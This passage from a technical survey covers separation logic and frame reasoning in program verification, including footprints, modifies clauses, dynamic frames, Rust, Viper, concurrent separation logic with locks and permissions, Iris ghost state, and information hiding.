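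Raza and Gardner's definition starts from the locality condition. If σ′ is a strictly smaller part of σ, then locality limits f(σ) to the outcomes in {σ − σ′} ∗ f(σ′). Each smaller part imposes such a limit, and together they impose the intersection of all of them, the local limit:

L_f(σ) = the intersection of {σ − σ′} ∗ f(σ′) over all σ′ strictly smaller than σ

A smaller part on which f faults imposes no limit, and if f faults on every smaller part, the local limit is ⊤. A state σ is a footprint of f if f(σ) is strictly below L_f(σ), meaning that the behaviour of f on σ is more specific than its behaviour on smaller states implies. A command usually has many footprints. For example, the footprints of a command that disposes of cell 42 are the one-cell heaps 42 ↦ v, one for each value v. On any larger heap that contains cell 42, the command's behaviour follows by locality from its behaviour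 on the one-cell heap.

For the program that allocates and frees, only the final value of x matters:

| Heap before | Values of x that smaller heaps allow | Actual values of x | Footprint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | no limit | any address | yes |
| 42 ↦ 3 | any address | any except 42 | yes |
| 10 ↦ 5 ∗ 42 ↦ 3 | any except 10 and 42 | any except 10 and 42 | no |

A two-cell heap is not a footprint because its one-cell parts already exclude both addresses. A complete specification of this program therefore needs only the empty heap and every one-cell heap.

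Raza and Gardner prove that this holds in general. By their essentiality theorem, a state is a footprint exactly when every complete specification has to cover it. To show that a complete specification can omit a state σ that is not a footprint, they take the largest specification, which lists the outcomes for every safe state, and delete σ. The frame rule recovers a limit on f(σ) from each smaller state, and since σ is not a footprint, the intersection of those limits is exactly f(σ).

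Footprints are also sufficient if the resource is well-founded, meaning that no state has an endless chain of smaller and smaller parts. Finite heaps meet this requirement because removing cells one at a time eventually leaves the empty heap. An induction from smaller states to larger ones shows that a local function's behaviour on its footprints determines its behaviour on all other states. For finite heaps, every local function therefore has a smallest complete specification, which covers just the footprints.

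O'Hearn's simpler definition can still be made to work. It fails in the standard theory because a heap consisting only of cell 42 implies that every other address is free, and adding a frame changes which addresses are free. Raza and Gardner represent the set F of free addresses as a separate part of the state, which only allocation and disposal need. On a state with F and no cells, the allocate-and-free program leaves F unchanged and sets x to a member of F. If the frame contains cell 42, then 42 cannot be in F, so x ≠ 42 follows without a second specification.

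In this model, wherever a primitive command is safe, it satisfies the locality condition with = in place of ⊑. Raza and Gardner prove that when all of a language's primitives do this, the footprints of every program are its smallest safe states. However, a state can contain only one free set, so two procedures that both allocate memory no longer have separate footprints.

### Resources that can cancel

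Two kinds of resource are not well-founded. In one kind, a state can be divided forever. Fractional permissions, which are shares of the right to use a cell, are an example. A read succeeds with any share, however small, so every complete specification can be shrunk further and none is smallest.

The other kind has what Raza and Gardner call negativity: two states, neither of them empty, join to form the empty state. The integers under addition have it, since 1 + (−1) = 0. Every integer is then part of every other, because n = m + (n − m), so "smaller" loses its usual meaning. The function that adds c has no footprints, since its value at n always follows from its value at n − 1. A complete specification still needs one entry, such as that 0 goes to c, but the entry can be for any integer. Without negativity, either the footprints alone give a complete specification or there is no smallest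 complete specification.

Negatives also make locality much more restrictive. Since 0 = −n + n, applying the condition in both directions gives f(n) = {n} ∗ f(0) for every n. A local function with a single outcome must therefore add the same constant to every integer. Heap commands have more freedom, such as copying a value or following a pointer, because no frame can cancel a cell that a command has read. Vectors under addition also have negatives, so the same restriction would apply to a transformer's residual stream if we treated addition as the way to join states.

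### Unchanged memory and leaked information

When the frame rule is sound for a command that always terminates with exactly one outcome, the frame cannot affect the result, since added state can neither alter that outcome nor remove it. A nondeterministic command can depend on the frame even when the rule is sound for it. Suppose C sets z to the last bit of cell 42 if the heap has that cell, and otherwise sets z to 0 or 1 arbitrarily. C is local because both values of z were possible on the smaller heap. The frame rule is therefore sound for C, and from {emp} C {(z = 0 ∨ z = 1) ∧ emp} we can correctly derive that cell 42 stays unchanged, even though C copies a bit of it into z. Raza and Gardner's definition of a footprint accounts for this dependence, since it makes each heap 42 ↦ v a footprint of C.

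Leaks inside a footprint are far more common. The program C = (y := [h]; [l] := y) copies a secret from cell h to a public cell l. It satisfies {h ↦ s ∗ l ↦ –} C {h ↦ s ∗ l ↦ s}, leaves h unchanged and touches no other cell. To state that a program does not leak, one has to compare its runs. The standard requirement is non-interference, which means that two runs with the same public inputs produce the same public outputs, whatever the secrets.

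*Hyper Separation Logic* (Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier, 2026) extends separation logic to such comparisons. In its triples, written [P] C [Q], the assertions describe sets of states. The triple means, roughly, that if a set of initial states satisfies P, the set of all states that C can reach from them satisfies Q. A new connective, ⋆, splits every state in a set into separate parts. The frame rule then derives [P ⋆ F] C [Q ⋆ F] from [P] C [Q], with four side conditions.

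- F must not assert that some state exists. After the command, this would imply that some run had finished, and C may never terminate.
- F must describe only normal states, not error states, since an error in the frame would stop C from running.
- C must not modify a variable in F, as in the ordinary rule.
- F must not rely on scaffold variables, auxiliary names for values that may stand for something different after the command. For example, "x points to δ" is true before and after [x] := 42 if δ can change, so the frame δ = 5 would not survive.

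Under these conditions, a frame can express a relation between runs as well as a fact about a single run. In one of their proofs, a procedure splits a public input into two cells, x and y. A second procedure then uses x and a secret, and the program adds that procedure's result to the contents of y. The frame for the second call is the assertion that y contains the same value in every run. An ordinary frame could preserve y's value within each run but could not express that the value is the same across runs.

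They also prove that a program leaks information about a secret number. The program reads the number, frees its cell, adds a random number from 0 to 9 and writes the sum to a new public cell. The output can be 15 if the secret is 6 but not if it is 5, so anyone who sees 15 can rule out 5. Disposal and allocation both obey the frame rule here, but neither prevents the leak.

### Building the rule into the meaning of a triple

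Assertions that something may happen create another difficulty. Some run of x := cons(0) from the empty heap returns address 42, but no run does once the frame contains cell 42. An ordinary triple restricts all outcomes, so it stays true when a frame removes some of them, but a claim that a particular outcome is possible may become false. Errors raise a similar problem for logics for proving that bugs exist, because disposing of x faults on the empty heap but succeeds when the frame supplies the cell. Gospodinov and colleagues therefore count a triple as valid only if it remains true under every frame that describes states one at a time, and they label faults due to missing cells as "unknown" outcomes. They prove that this makes their general frame rule sound, and have checked the proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

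Designers of separation logics have long used this device, known as baking in the frame rule. Li, Doenges and Azevedo de Amorim (2026), in *Fibered Separation Logic*, give it a general theory. They work with weakest preconditions, where wp c Q describes the states from which c is sure to end in Q, and {P} c {Q} means that P implies wp c Q. The frame rule is then the law that F ∗ wp c Q implies wp c (F ∗ Q). Given a definition of wp that violates this law, the repaired version is

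wpᶠ c Q = for every assertion F, F −∗ wp c (Q ∗ F)

A state satisfies it if, whatever separate state we add, c ends with Q true of one part and the addition intact.

Li and colleagues prove that this is the smallest possible repair. For ordinary assertions, suppose wp′ is any stricter version of wp that obeys the frame law. Then F ∗ wp′ c Q implies wp′ c (F ∗ Q), which implies wp c (F ∗ Q). Since this holds for every F, wp′ c Q implies wpᶠ c Q. So wpᶠ excludes only what the frame rule requires it to exclude, and if wp already obeys the rule, wpᶠ is the same as wp. They prove the result using category theory so that it also applies to separation logics for resources other than heaps, such as running time and probability.

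The repair lets a language keep commands that are not local, but it limits what anyone can prove about them. Li and colleagues give the example of a command that wipes the whole heap. On a naive reading, it satisfies {emp} wipe {emp}, and the frame rule fails. Under wpᶠ, no specification of wipe applies to any state, because wipe deletes even a one-cell frame. The command that tests whether address 42 is in use can still be specified. The triple with postcondition b = 0 on the empty heap is no longer valid, but {emp} C {(b = 0 ∨ b = 1) ∧ emp} is, and so is {42 ↦ 3} C {b = 1 ∧ 42 ↦ 3}. Anyone who wants to prove which result the test gives has to include the cell in the precondition.

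## How do modifies clauses and ownership state what a component leaves unchanged?

In separation logic, a procedure's precondition also limits the memory that the procedure may use, and the frame rule relies on that limit. Many verification tools use ordinary logic, in which a precondition describes the whole heap, so they need another way to state what a procedure leaves unchanged. Examples are a list in the specification of what the procedure may modify, or a restriction on which references a program may hold.

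One small example illustrates all of them. Two objects, a and b, each keep a set of numbers. Each has two private fields: items refers to an array that stores the numbers, and size counts them. Object a is object 1 and uses array 3, while b is object 2 and uses array 4. Initially, a holds {2, 5} and b holds {7}. The program then calls a.insert(9). If array 3 is full, insert first moves a's numbers to a larger array. When verifying the caller, we want to conclude that b still holds {7}.

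If set(a, S) means that a and its array store the set S, separation logic needs only

{set(a, S)} a.insert(x) {set(a, S ∪ {x})}

and the caller adds set(b, {7}) as the frame.

### Modifies and reads clauses

A modifies clause lists the locations that a procedure may change. In JML, a specification language for Java, the clause for insert is `assignable size, items, items[*]`, where `items[*]` covers every element of the array. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, it is `modifies this, items`, where `this` is the object that receives the call. Tools for both languages verify one method at a time. According to OpenJML's *JML Reference Manual*, a verifier checks that each method meets its own specification, assuming that the specifications of the methods it calls are correct.

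Leino (2008), in *Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software*, a set of lecture notes, shows what the theorem prover receives. Dafny's translation treats the heap as one large table, H, with an entry for each object and field. A call may replace the entire table with a new one, H′, so without further information the caller would know nothing about b afterwards. The modifies clause supplies this formula, in which M is the set of listed objects:

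for every object o and field f, H′[o, f] = H[o, f], or o ∈ M, or o did not exist in H.

For a.insert(9), M is {1, 3}. Objects 2 and 4 existed before the call and are not in M, so all their fields and elements keep their values. The caller's proof has to show that a and b are different objects with different arrays. If both sets used array 3, the formula would not guarantee that b's numbers stay the same.

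Dafny checks every assignment in the body of insert and rejects any that changes an existing object outside M. If insert calls another method, everything that method may modify must also be in M. These checks ensure that the formula holds at the end of the body, so no one has to prove it separately for each method.

Tools define modification differently. According to the Dafny manual, any write counts, even one that stores the value already there. In the C specification language ACSL, a location counts as modified only if its value after the call differs from its value before. So insert could set b's size to 0 and restore it before returning without modifying b. A caller that reads b only after the call would not see the temporary change.

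The caller's fact concerns the set that b represents, which a function such as b.elements() computes from the heap. A reads clause lists the objects on which a function's value may depend, and Dafny checks that the function's body reads nothing else. The prover then receives a second axiom, that the function has the same value in any two heaps that agree on every object in its reads clause. Since b.elements() reads {2, 4} and a.insert(9) modifies {1, 3}, the value is still {7}. Leino explains that the prover needs this axiom even when it has the function's definition, because proving from a recursive definition that a change elsewhere has no effect usually takes induction, which automatic provers of this kind don't do unaided.

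### Lists that change as the program runs

The clause `modifies this, items` reveals that the set uses an array. A programmer who replaces the array with a tree must rewrite the clause, and no fixed list of fields covers all the nodes of a tree. Callers' modifies clauses must change too, because they must cover everything `insert` modifies. One early remedy, data groups, lets a public name stand for a group of private fields.

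Kassios (2006), in *Dynamic Frames*, offered a more flexible remedy, in which the frame is an expression whose value can change while the program runs. In Dafny, programmers usually store it in a ghost field, which exists only for the proof and is absent from the compiled program. The field, often named Repr, holds the set of objects that currently represent the data. The specification of insert becomes:

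```
method insert(x: int)
  requires Valid()
  modifies Repr
  ensures Valid() && fresh(Repr - old(Repr))
  ensures elements() == old(elements()) + {x}
```

The function Valid() expresses the object's invariant, including that Repr contains the object itself and its array. Using this specification in a caller requires knowing only that a.Repr and b.Repr have no object in common, not that there is an array.

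Suppose array 3 is full, so insert allocates array 5 and a.Repr changes from {1, 3} to {1, 5}. Since b.Repr is {2, 4}, the call leaves b's fields and elements unchanged, and the reads clauses of Valid() and elements() imply that b is still valid and still holds {7}. The clause with fresh means that any object added to Repr is new. Array 5 therefore cannot be in b.Repr, and the two sets are still disjoint when the program calls a.insert(10). Without that clause, the specification would allow array 4 to be added to a.Repr, and the caller could not show that the next insertion leaves b unchanged.

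Repr may be larger than the footprint in Raza and Gardner's sense, since it limits what insert may change without showing what each call needs. The programmer must also keep Repr up to date. Leino's method for reversing a list in place has extra assignments to two ghost fields, and its loop invariant includes an explicit condition that the reversed and unreversed parts have disjoint footprints. Reynolds's invariant for the same algorithm expresses this with a single ∗. But Leino's proof uses only ordinary first-order logic, and the prover Z3 verified the method in about a second. Dafny also has an experimental feature that generates much of the standard text for Repr.

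*Local Reasoning for Global Invariants, Part I* (Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg, 2013) builds a full program logic, called region logic, on this idea. It uses regions, which are sets of object references, to describe the locations that a command reads, writes or allocates. Its frame rule preserves an assertion if the command writes none of the locations the assertion depends on, even if the command reads some of them. For example, a method call a.addAll(b) might insert all of b's elements into a. In basic separation logic, the precondition must include b's memory because the method reads it, so b cannot be in the frame, and the postcondition must state that b's set is unchanged. In region logic, the frame rule establishes this because the method does not write to b's memory.

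When a frame depends on the state, changing the state can change the frame. Banerjee and colleagues describe this by noting that "effects can have effects". For example, the expression a.Repr denotes {1, 3} before an insertion and {1, 5} after it. The effect of two insertions in a row is therefore not simply the union of two expressions evaluated in the same state. Dafny avoids ambiguity by always evaluating a modifies clause in the state in which the method starts.

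Their main example is a tree in which every node records how many nodes lie at or below it. Adding a child to node n changes the recorded size of n and all its ancestors. A client that holds a different node, d, therefore can't conclude that d's size is unchanged just because d is not n, since d may be an ancestor of n. The frame condition has to identify n's ancestors, and a ghost region in each node makes this possible without a general definition of reachability.

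### Ownership of objects

With ownership, the caller only needs to know that a and b are different objects. Each object has at most one owner, and a owns array 3 because the programmer has marked the field items as owned. In the strictest systems, every chain of references from outside to an owned object passes through its owner, so b cannot refer to array 3. The type checker enforces this for all objects of the class.

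The modifies clause can now be just `modifies this`. In a verification method for the language Spec#, permission to modify an object includes permission to modify everything it owns, directly or through other owned objects. The array does not appear in the specification, so a programmer can replace it with a tree whose nodes the object owns and keep the same modifies clause.

The discipline excludes some useful programs. An iterator, an object that steps through a's elements, normally keeps its own reference to array 3, which the strictest systems forbid. More permissive systems, such as universe types, let any object hold a reference for reading but require changes to go through the owner. Neither kind of system suits the tree with recorded sizes. A parent would naturally own its children, but clients call methods directly on a child, and those methods change the parent. Banerjee and colleagues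 regard ownership as the most successful discipline of its kind, but report that it does not apply to many common designs.

### Exclusive references in Rust

Rust brought a form of ownership into mainstream programming. Each value has one owner. A program can lend it out through shared references, written &T, which ordinarily permit only reading, or through one exclusive reference, written &mut T, which also permits writing. A part of the compiler called the borrow checker ensures that while the exclusive reference is in use, the program cannot reach the value in any other way. The Rust version of insert has the signature

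```
fn insert(&mut self, x: u64)
```

The call `a.insert(9)` borrows `a` exclusively. If `b` is a separate variable that owns its own array, the call has no access to `b`, so `b` does not change. The type `&mut self` takes the place of the modifies clause.

Verus, a verifier for Rust, relies on the borrow checker to enforce this guarantee and leaves the heap out of most of its formulas (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, *Verus*, 2023). It represents an exclusive reference by two values, one before the call and one after. For a.insert(9), the prover receives a₀ and a₁ with a₁ = a₀ ∪ {9}, but only one constant for b, so the fact b = {7} remains available after the call. Dafny's prover would have to derive the same fact from the formula about all objects and fields.

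The resulting specifications can be short. In *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, Crichton (2026) verified a set that stores each possible element as one bit in an array of 64-bit words. Its `contains` method has two preconditions, that the number is within range and that the set is well formed. A well-formed set has the right number of words, with zeros in any unused bits at the end. This definition is hidden from other modules, and neither precondition mentions aliasing.

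Some data structures do not fit Rust's ownership rules. In a doubly linked list, two neighbours point to each node, so a node has no single owner. Verus handles such pointers with ghost permissions. A permission records an address and the value stored there, much as x ↦ v does. A program needs the permission to read or write through the pointer, and Rust's type checker rejects code that copies it. Freeing the memory uses up the permission, so a later read fails to compile.

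Rust also has types, such as Cell, whose contents can change through a shared reference. If a and b refer to the same Cell, an insertion into a may change b. For such types, a Verus proof can either track the contents with a permission or treat each read as returning an unknown value that satisfies a stated invariant.

Cell and many other parts of Rust's standard library rely on unsafe code, where the programmer is responsible for following rules that the compiler cannot check. In 2018, Ralf Jung and colleagues published RustBelt, a machine-checked proof about a core language that models much of Rust. They interpret each type as an assertion in a separation logic. Owning a value means owning its memory, and holding an exclusive reference means owning that memory until the loan ends. They prove that a well-typed program has no illegal memory accesses or data races, provided that each library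 containing unsafe code satisfies the assertions for its types. They also prove that several such libraries, including Cell, meet this condition. This is why safe code can rely on a library whose internals break the borrowing rules. The theorem does not establish that insert adds the right number.

### From unique references to a triple

Cogent, a language for systems software, uses uniqueness types, which require every mutable value to have just one usable reference. A Cogent program can call functions written in C, and the compiler cannot check that they respect this requirement. O'Connor, Linares Arévalo and Rizkallah (2023), in *Uniqueness is Separation*, state what such a function must guarantee. Let p be the set of addresses that its input can reach, and p′ the set that its output can reach. The function must satisfy three frame conditions for every address ℓ:

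- Leak freedom: if ℓ is in p but not in p′, it is free afterwards.
- Fresh allocation: if ℓ is in p′ but not in p, it was free before.
- Inertia: if ℓ is in neither set, its contents do not change.

If each object in the example is one address, and insert frees the old array when it allocates the new one, then p = {1, 3} and p′ = {1, 5}. The conditions require that 3 is free afterwards, that 5 was free before, and that 2 and 4 keep their contents. Inertia corresponds to Dafny's formula, and fresh allocation corresponds to the clause about Repr. Leak freedom has no counterpart in Dafny, where objects are never freed explicitly.

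O'Connor and colleagues sketch a proof that one triple implies all three conditions:

{∗ over ℓ ∈ p of ∃v. ℓ ↦ v} C {∗ over ℓ ∈ p′ of ∃v. ℓ ↦ v}

The precondition describes a heap with exactly the addresses in p, each with some content. To see why the triple suffices, we can split the full heap into σ₁, which has the addresses in p, and σ₂, which has the others. By the triple, running C on σ₁ gives a heap σ₁′ with the addresses in p′. By the frame rule, running C on the full heap gives σ₁′ together with σ₂, two heaps with no address in common. Address 3 was in σ₁, so it is not in σ₂. It is not in σ₁′ either, so C has freed it. Address 5 is in σ₁′, so it cannot be in σ₂. Since it was not in σ₁ either, it was free before C ran. Addresses 2 and 4 are in σ₂, which C leaves unchanged.

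The three conditions do not imply the triple. Suppose a C version of insert reads array 4 and copies a number from it into a's set. All three conditions can still hold, because array 4 does not change, but the triple fails because the function would fault on a heap that contained only objects 1 and 3. Satisfying a modifies clause does not imply the triple either, because the clause limits what a method changes but lets it read any memory.

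### What Rust's types leave unproved

A version of insert could pass Rust's type checker and still delete the 5 from a's own set. It could also panic (stop with an error) by indexing past the end of the array, or contain unsafe code that writes into b's array through a raw pointer, which the borrow checker does not track. These faults correspond to the three classes of properties that *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) lists as beyond what the compiler can check: functional correctness, absence of panics and the soundness of unsafe operations.

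Kani checks Rust programs for all these problems by exhaustive search, either up to a bound on the number of loop iterations or, with suitable annotations, without a bound. It also accepts specifications with modifies clauses. For a parameter of type &mut T, Kani infers a clause listing all the memory reachable through mutable references, and the programmer can shorten the list. Kani cannot determine what memory is reachable through a raw pointer, so the programmer must write the clause by hand. If there is no clause, Kani reports any write through the pointer as an error.

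Once Kani has verified insert, it can use the specification in place of the code when it checks a caller. It assigns arbitrary values to everything in the modifies list, assumes the postcondition, and keeps the caller's other facts. This is sound only if no location outside the list aliases one inside it. The borrow checker guarantees this for safe code, but in unsafe code, where raw pointers can give one cell two names, the programmer has to ensure it. Kani doesn't model the detailed rules for which pointers unsafe code may use while a reference exists. A project described in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) uses VeriFast, a tool based on separation logic, to rule out violations of those rules in the functions it covers.

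### Permissions in the precondition

Implicit dynamic frames, which Jan Smans, Bart Jacobs and Frank Piessens introduced in 2008, combine the frames of separation logic with the ordinary expressions of Dafny. The verification system Viper, from ETH Zurich, uses this style. Its assertion acc(a.size) means permission to access the field a.size, and an assertion may mention the value of a field only if it also includes permission for that field. A predicate set(a) can bundle the permissions for a's two fields and its array. The specification of insert is then:

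```
method insert(a: Ref, x: Int)
  requires set(a)
  ensures  set(a) && elements(a) == old(elements(a)) union Set(x)
```

Viper has no modifies clause. At a call, it takes the permissions in the precondition away from the caller, discards facts about locations for which the caller has no permission left, and then adds the permissions and facts in the postcondition. The caller of insert keeps its permission to set(b) throughout, so Viper retains the fact that elements(b) is {7}.

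The conjunction && adds permissions, so acc(a.size) && acc(b.size) implies that a and b differ, as ∗ would. Permissions can also be fractional, but writing to a location requires the full permission. Prusti, a Rust verifier built on Viper, derives the permissions from Rust's types, so its users seldom write them.

| Style | Who writes the frame | What the tool checks | Are private fields hidden? | What sharing is forbidden? |
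|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of fields | Author of the specification | Each write and call | No | None |
| Dynamic frames and regions | Author, who also updates ghost sets | Each write and call, and the ghost sets | Yes | None, but callers must show that frames are disjoint |
| Ownership types | Author marks owned fields | References, through the type checker | Yes | Outside references to owned objects, or writes through them |
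| Rust | Author chooses &mut or & | Borrowing, in safe code | Yes | Any other use of a value during an exclusive loan |
| Permissions | Author, through the precondition | Permission for each access | Yes, inside predicates | Any other access while one part of the program can write |

The differences matter when a program uses the same object twice. The call a.addAll(a) adds a set's elements to itself, so it should change nothing. With dynamic frames, the specification can allow the call, but the method's author must then prove that the loop works when it reads and writes the same array. Rust rejects the call if the method takes an exclusive reference to one set and a shared reference to the other. In Viper, a precondition that asks for set(a) and set(b) separately rules out the call, because it would require set(a) twice and the caller holds it only once. With these Rust and Viper signatures,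 the method's author doesn't have to handle the case where both sets are the same, but a caller who needs that case must write it separately.

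## What can be said when storage really is shared?

The forms of ownership and permissions described so far keep the rest of a program away from a piece of memory while one part changes it. Many programs cannot work that way because their parts communicate through shared memory. Threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, exchange data through buffers, and all procedures that allocate memory take it from the same pool of free cells. Proofs about such programs can still be local if everything that uses the shared memory obeys some restriction, and the methods differ mainly in what that restriction is.

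### Locks and the transfer of ownership

Threads that use separate memory need only one new rule. Write C₁ ∥ C₂ for running two commands at the same time. Then

from {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂} infer {P₁ ∗ P₂} C₁ ∥ C₂ {Q₁ ∗ Q₂},

provided that neither command modifies a variable that the other uses or that occurs in the other's precondition or postcondition. With ∧ in place of ∗ the rule would be unsound, since one thread could change a cell that the other's assertions describe. DispTree's two recursive calls can run in parallel under this rule, as O'Hearn shows in his 2019 review, because the subtrees have no node in common.

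Threads that communicate usually protect the common memory with a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. Brookes and O'Hearn, in *Concurrent Separation Logic* (2016), look back on the logic they developed for this case. It attaches an invariant I to each lock, an assertion about the memory that the lock protects. The command "with r when B do C" waits until lock r is free and B is true, runs C while holding the lock, and then releases it. Its rule is

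from {(P ∗ I) ∧ B} C {Q ∗ I} infer {P} with r when B do C {Q}.

A thread that takes the lock gains the protected memory and can assume that the invariant I holds. It may break I while it holds the lock but must restore it before releasing the lock. The rule's conclusion does not mention I, so the rest of the thread's proof can ignore the shared memory.

Their main example is a buffer with room for one pointer. The variable c holds the pointer, and full records whether there is one:

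```
put(x) = with buf when ¬full do  c := x;  full := true
get(y) = with buf when full  do  y := c;  full := false
```

The invariant I is (full ∧ c ↦ –) ∨ (¬full ∧ emp), so the buffer owns a cell exactly when it is full. The proof of the body of put is short:

```
{ (x ↦ – ∗ I) ∧ ¬full }
{ x ↦ – }
c := x;  full := true
{ full ∧ c ↦ – }
{ emp ∗ I }
```

The rule for locks then gives {x ↦ –} put(x) {emp}, and a similar proof gives {emp} get(y) {y ↦ –}. One thread can now create a cell and send it to another thread, which disposes of it:

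```
{ emp }              { emp }
x := cons(5);        get(y);
{ x ↦ – }            { y ↦ – }
put(x)               dispose y
{ emp }              { emp }
```

After put(x), the variable x still holds the cell's address, and the cell may still exist. But the sender's assertion is emp, so the sender cannot be proved safe if it writes [x] := 7 at this point. The proof should fail, because the receiver may already have disposed of the cell. In a thread's proof, emp means that the thread has no right to use any cell, although other threads may own many. Ownership of the cell has passed from one thread to the other without changing the cell itself.

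This transfer made the logic hard to prove sound. O'Hearn tried in 2001 and 2002 without success, then turned to Stephen Brookes, who completed a proof in 2004. The proof relies on the heap being divisible, at every moment, into the parts that each thread owns and the parts that belong to the locks. It also requires lock invariants to be precise, meaning that at most one part of any heap satisfies the invariant. The buffer's invariant is precise because full and c determine which cell, if any, belongs to the buffer.

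John Reynolds found that imprecise invariants can lead to a contradiction. Suppose the invariant of lock r is simply true, and a thread that owns x ↦ – takes the lock and immediately releases it. Since x ↦ – ∗ true implies emp ∗ true, we can prove that the thread ends with emp, its cell having passed to the lock. We can also prove that the same command takes emp to emp, and adding x ↦ – as a frame shows that the thread ends with x ↦ –. Hoare logic has a rule that combines two postconditions of the same command, which here gives emp ∧ x ↦ –. No heap satisfies this, yet the command terminates normally. Viktor Vafeiadis later proved that imprecise invariants are sound if the logic omits the rule for combining postconditions.

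### Shares of a cell

Several threads can safely read the same cell as long as none of them writes to it. The parallel rule does not allow this, because x ↦ 7 can go to only one thread. John Boyland suggested dividing the right to use a cell into fractions, and Bornat, Calcagno and colleagues (2005), in *Permission Accounting in Separation Logic*, built the idea into the logic. Write z(x ↦ v) for a share z of the cell, with 0 < z ≤ 1. Any share is enough for reading, but writing and disposing require the whole. For positive z and w with a sum of at most 1,

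z(x ↦ v) ∗ w(x ↦ v) is equivalent to (z + w)(x ↦ v).

A program that has stored 7 in a cell can split x ↦ 7 into ½(x ↦ 7) ∗ ½(x ↦ 7), start two threads that each read the cell, and join the halves when both finish. It then owns the whole cell again and can dispose of it.

The frame rule ensures that a thread with a half share leaves the cell unchanged. Suppose a command satisfied {½(x ↦ 7)} C {½(x ↦ 8)}. With the other half as the frame, the postcondition would be ½(x ↦ 8) ∗ ½(x ↦ 7). Shares of the same cell must agree on its contents, so no heap satisfies this postcondition and C could never terminate. A thread can therefore rely on the value while it keeps any share of the cell.

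The proof has to keep track of every share, because if a thread loses its share, no one can ever prove a write to that cell again. Some programs let readers come and go and record only how many there are. For these, Bornat and colleagues add counting permissions. A central permission records how many read permissions the program has split off from it and allows writing only when that number is zero.

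They also report difficulty with recursively defined structures. If every ↦ in the definition of a tree stands for a half share, a node's left and right subtrees can consist of the same cells, because the two half shares of each cell add up to one full share. The ∗ between the subtrees then no longer prevents them from sharing nodes.

### Ghost state and Iris

A lock invariant can be too weak to prove what a program computes. Suppose cell c contains 0, and each of two threads takes the lock, adds 1 to c and releases the lock. The invariant "c ↦ n for some n" is enough to prove that neither thread faults, but not that c ends up as 2. Once a thread releases the lock, its proof can't assume that c still contains the value the thread wrote, since the other thread may change it.

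The usual remedy is ghost state, which exists only in the proof. Let the ghost variables a and b record what each thread has added so far, and strengthen the invariant to

for some m and n, c ↦ m + n ∗ ½(a ↦ m) ∗ ½(b ↦ n).

The first thread keeps the other half of a, and the second keeps the other half of b. When the first thread takes the lock, it has both halves of a. The halves agree, so m is 0. The thread adds 1 to the cell, changes a to 1 in the proof, and returns one half of a when it releases the lock. It ends with ½(a ↦ 1), whatever the second thread has done, and the second thread ends with ½(b ↦ 1). Once both have finished, these shares and the invariant imply that c contains 1 + 1 = 2.

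Iris, the framework in which Jung and colleagues built RustBelt, lets users define new kinds of ghost state. Krebbers, Jung and colleagues explain in *The Essence of Higher-Order Concurrent Separation Logic* (2017) that its designers wanted to reduce the many mechanisms of concurrent separation logics to two, partial commutative monoids and invariants. A partial commutative monoid is a set of resources with a partial operation for combining them, much like a separation algebra. A thread needs no lock to use the memory an Iris invariant describes, but it may use that memory only for a single indivisible step and must restore the invariant by the end of that step.

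A proof may change ghost state at any point, but only by a frame-preserving update. In the definition that *Leaf* (2023) gives, resource r may become s if

for every resource f, whenever r combined with f is valid, s combined with f is valid too.

f stands for anything the other threads might own. A thread that holds only ½(a ↦ 0) cannot change it to ½(a ↦ 1), because f could be the other half, which still records 0. A thread that holds both halves can change the value to 1, because no other share of a can exist.

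*Formal Verification of Chase-Lev Deque in Concurrent Separation Logic* (2023) introduces ghost state with the example of a number that can only increase. One thread owns the current value, and any thread may keep snapshots of earlier values. Raising the value from 5 to 6 preserves every frame, since other threads can hold only snapshots of at most 5. The owner may not lower it to 4, because another thread may hold a snapshot of 5. A thread with that snapshot can therefore rely on the number staying at least 5, even as other threads change it.

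In the original logic, the frame rule is a theorem about what commands do to memory. In Iris, respecting frames is also a condition on each ghost update, and users decide what the frames can be. The views framework of Thomas Dinsdale-Young and colleagues bases a general theory on a similar condition, that every step of a program must preserve every possible context. Brookes and O'Hearn report that the framework accommodates even the older rely-guarantee method, in which each thread's specification lists the changes it may make and those it must tolerate from others.

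*Completeness of Logical Atomicity for Linearizability in Concurrent Separation Logic* (2026) points out that Iris is affine, meaning that P ∗ Q implies P. A proof in Iris can therefore discard a resource at any time, so DispTree's specification would not show that the procedure frees the tree. The same was true in the earliest version of separation logic.

### A module's private memory

Sharing also occurs in programs with a single thread. Suppose a memory manager keeps unused two-cell blocks in a linked list, with the address of the first block in the variable f. To free a block, it puts the block at the front:

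free(x) = [x + 1] := f; f := x

A client should be able to use the simple specifications {emp} alloc(x) {x ↦ –, –} and {x ↦ –, –} free(x) {emp}, which do not mention the list. The ordinary frame rule cannot hide the list, because a frame must stay unchanged and every call to free changes the list.

O'Hearn, Yang and Reynolds, in *Separation and Information Hiding* (2009), solve this with the hypothetical frame rule. For a module with one procedure k, it is:

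from "if {p} k {q}, then {P} C {Q}" infer "if {p ∗ r} k {q ∗ r}, then {P ∗ r} C {Q ∗ r}".

C is the client's code and r is the module's invariant, such as "f points to a list of unused blocks". The client's proof uses the procedures' specifications without r. The module's author proves that each procedure meets its specification with r added to the precondition and postcondition. Each call may change the contents of the private memory, as long as r still holds afterwards. The client may change the variables in r only by calling the module's procedures, and r must be precise, for the same reason that a lock invariant must be.

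After free(x), the client still has the block's address. If it then ran [x + 1] := x, it would turn the free list into a cycle. A C compiler would accept this code, but no one can prove it correct, because the client no longer owns the block. If the module's author replaces the free list with another structure, the proofs about clients remain valid.

### Two bits in one cell

With locks and modules, memory is still divided at every moment, though the division changes. Fictional separation logic, which Jonas Jensen and Lars Birkedal introduced in 2012, lets clients reason as if two pieces of data were separate even when they occupy the same cell.

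An example in Jensen's (2014) thesis, *Enabling Concise and Modular Specifications in Separation Logic*, is a module that stores pairs of bits. Its specification uses B₁(p, b) for "the first bit of pair p is b" and B₂(p, b) for the second. A client that creates a pair receives B₁(p, 0) ∗ B₂(p, 0). The procedure that sets the first bit satisfies

{B₁(p, –)} set₁(p, b) {B₁(p, b)}

so the client can use B₂(p, 1) as a frame for the call. If each bit has its own cell, this is ordinary separation logic. A more economical module puts both bits into one cell, as the number b₁ + 2b₂. In ordinary separation logic both assertions would then require cell p, and B₁ ∗ B₂ would be false.

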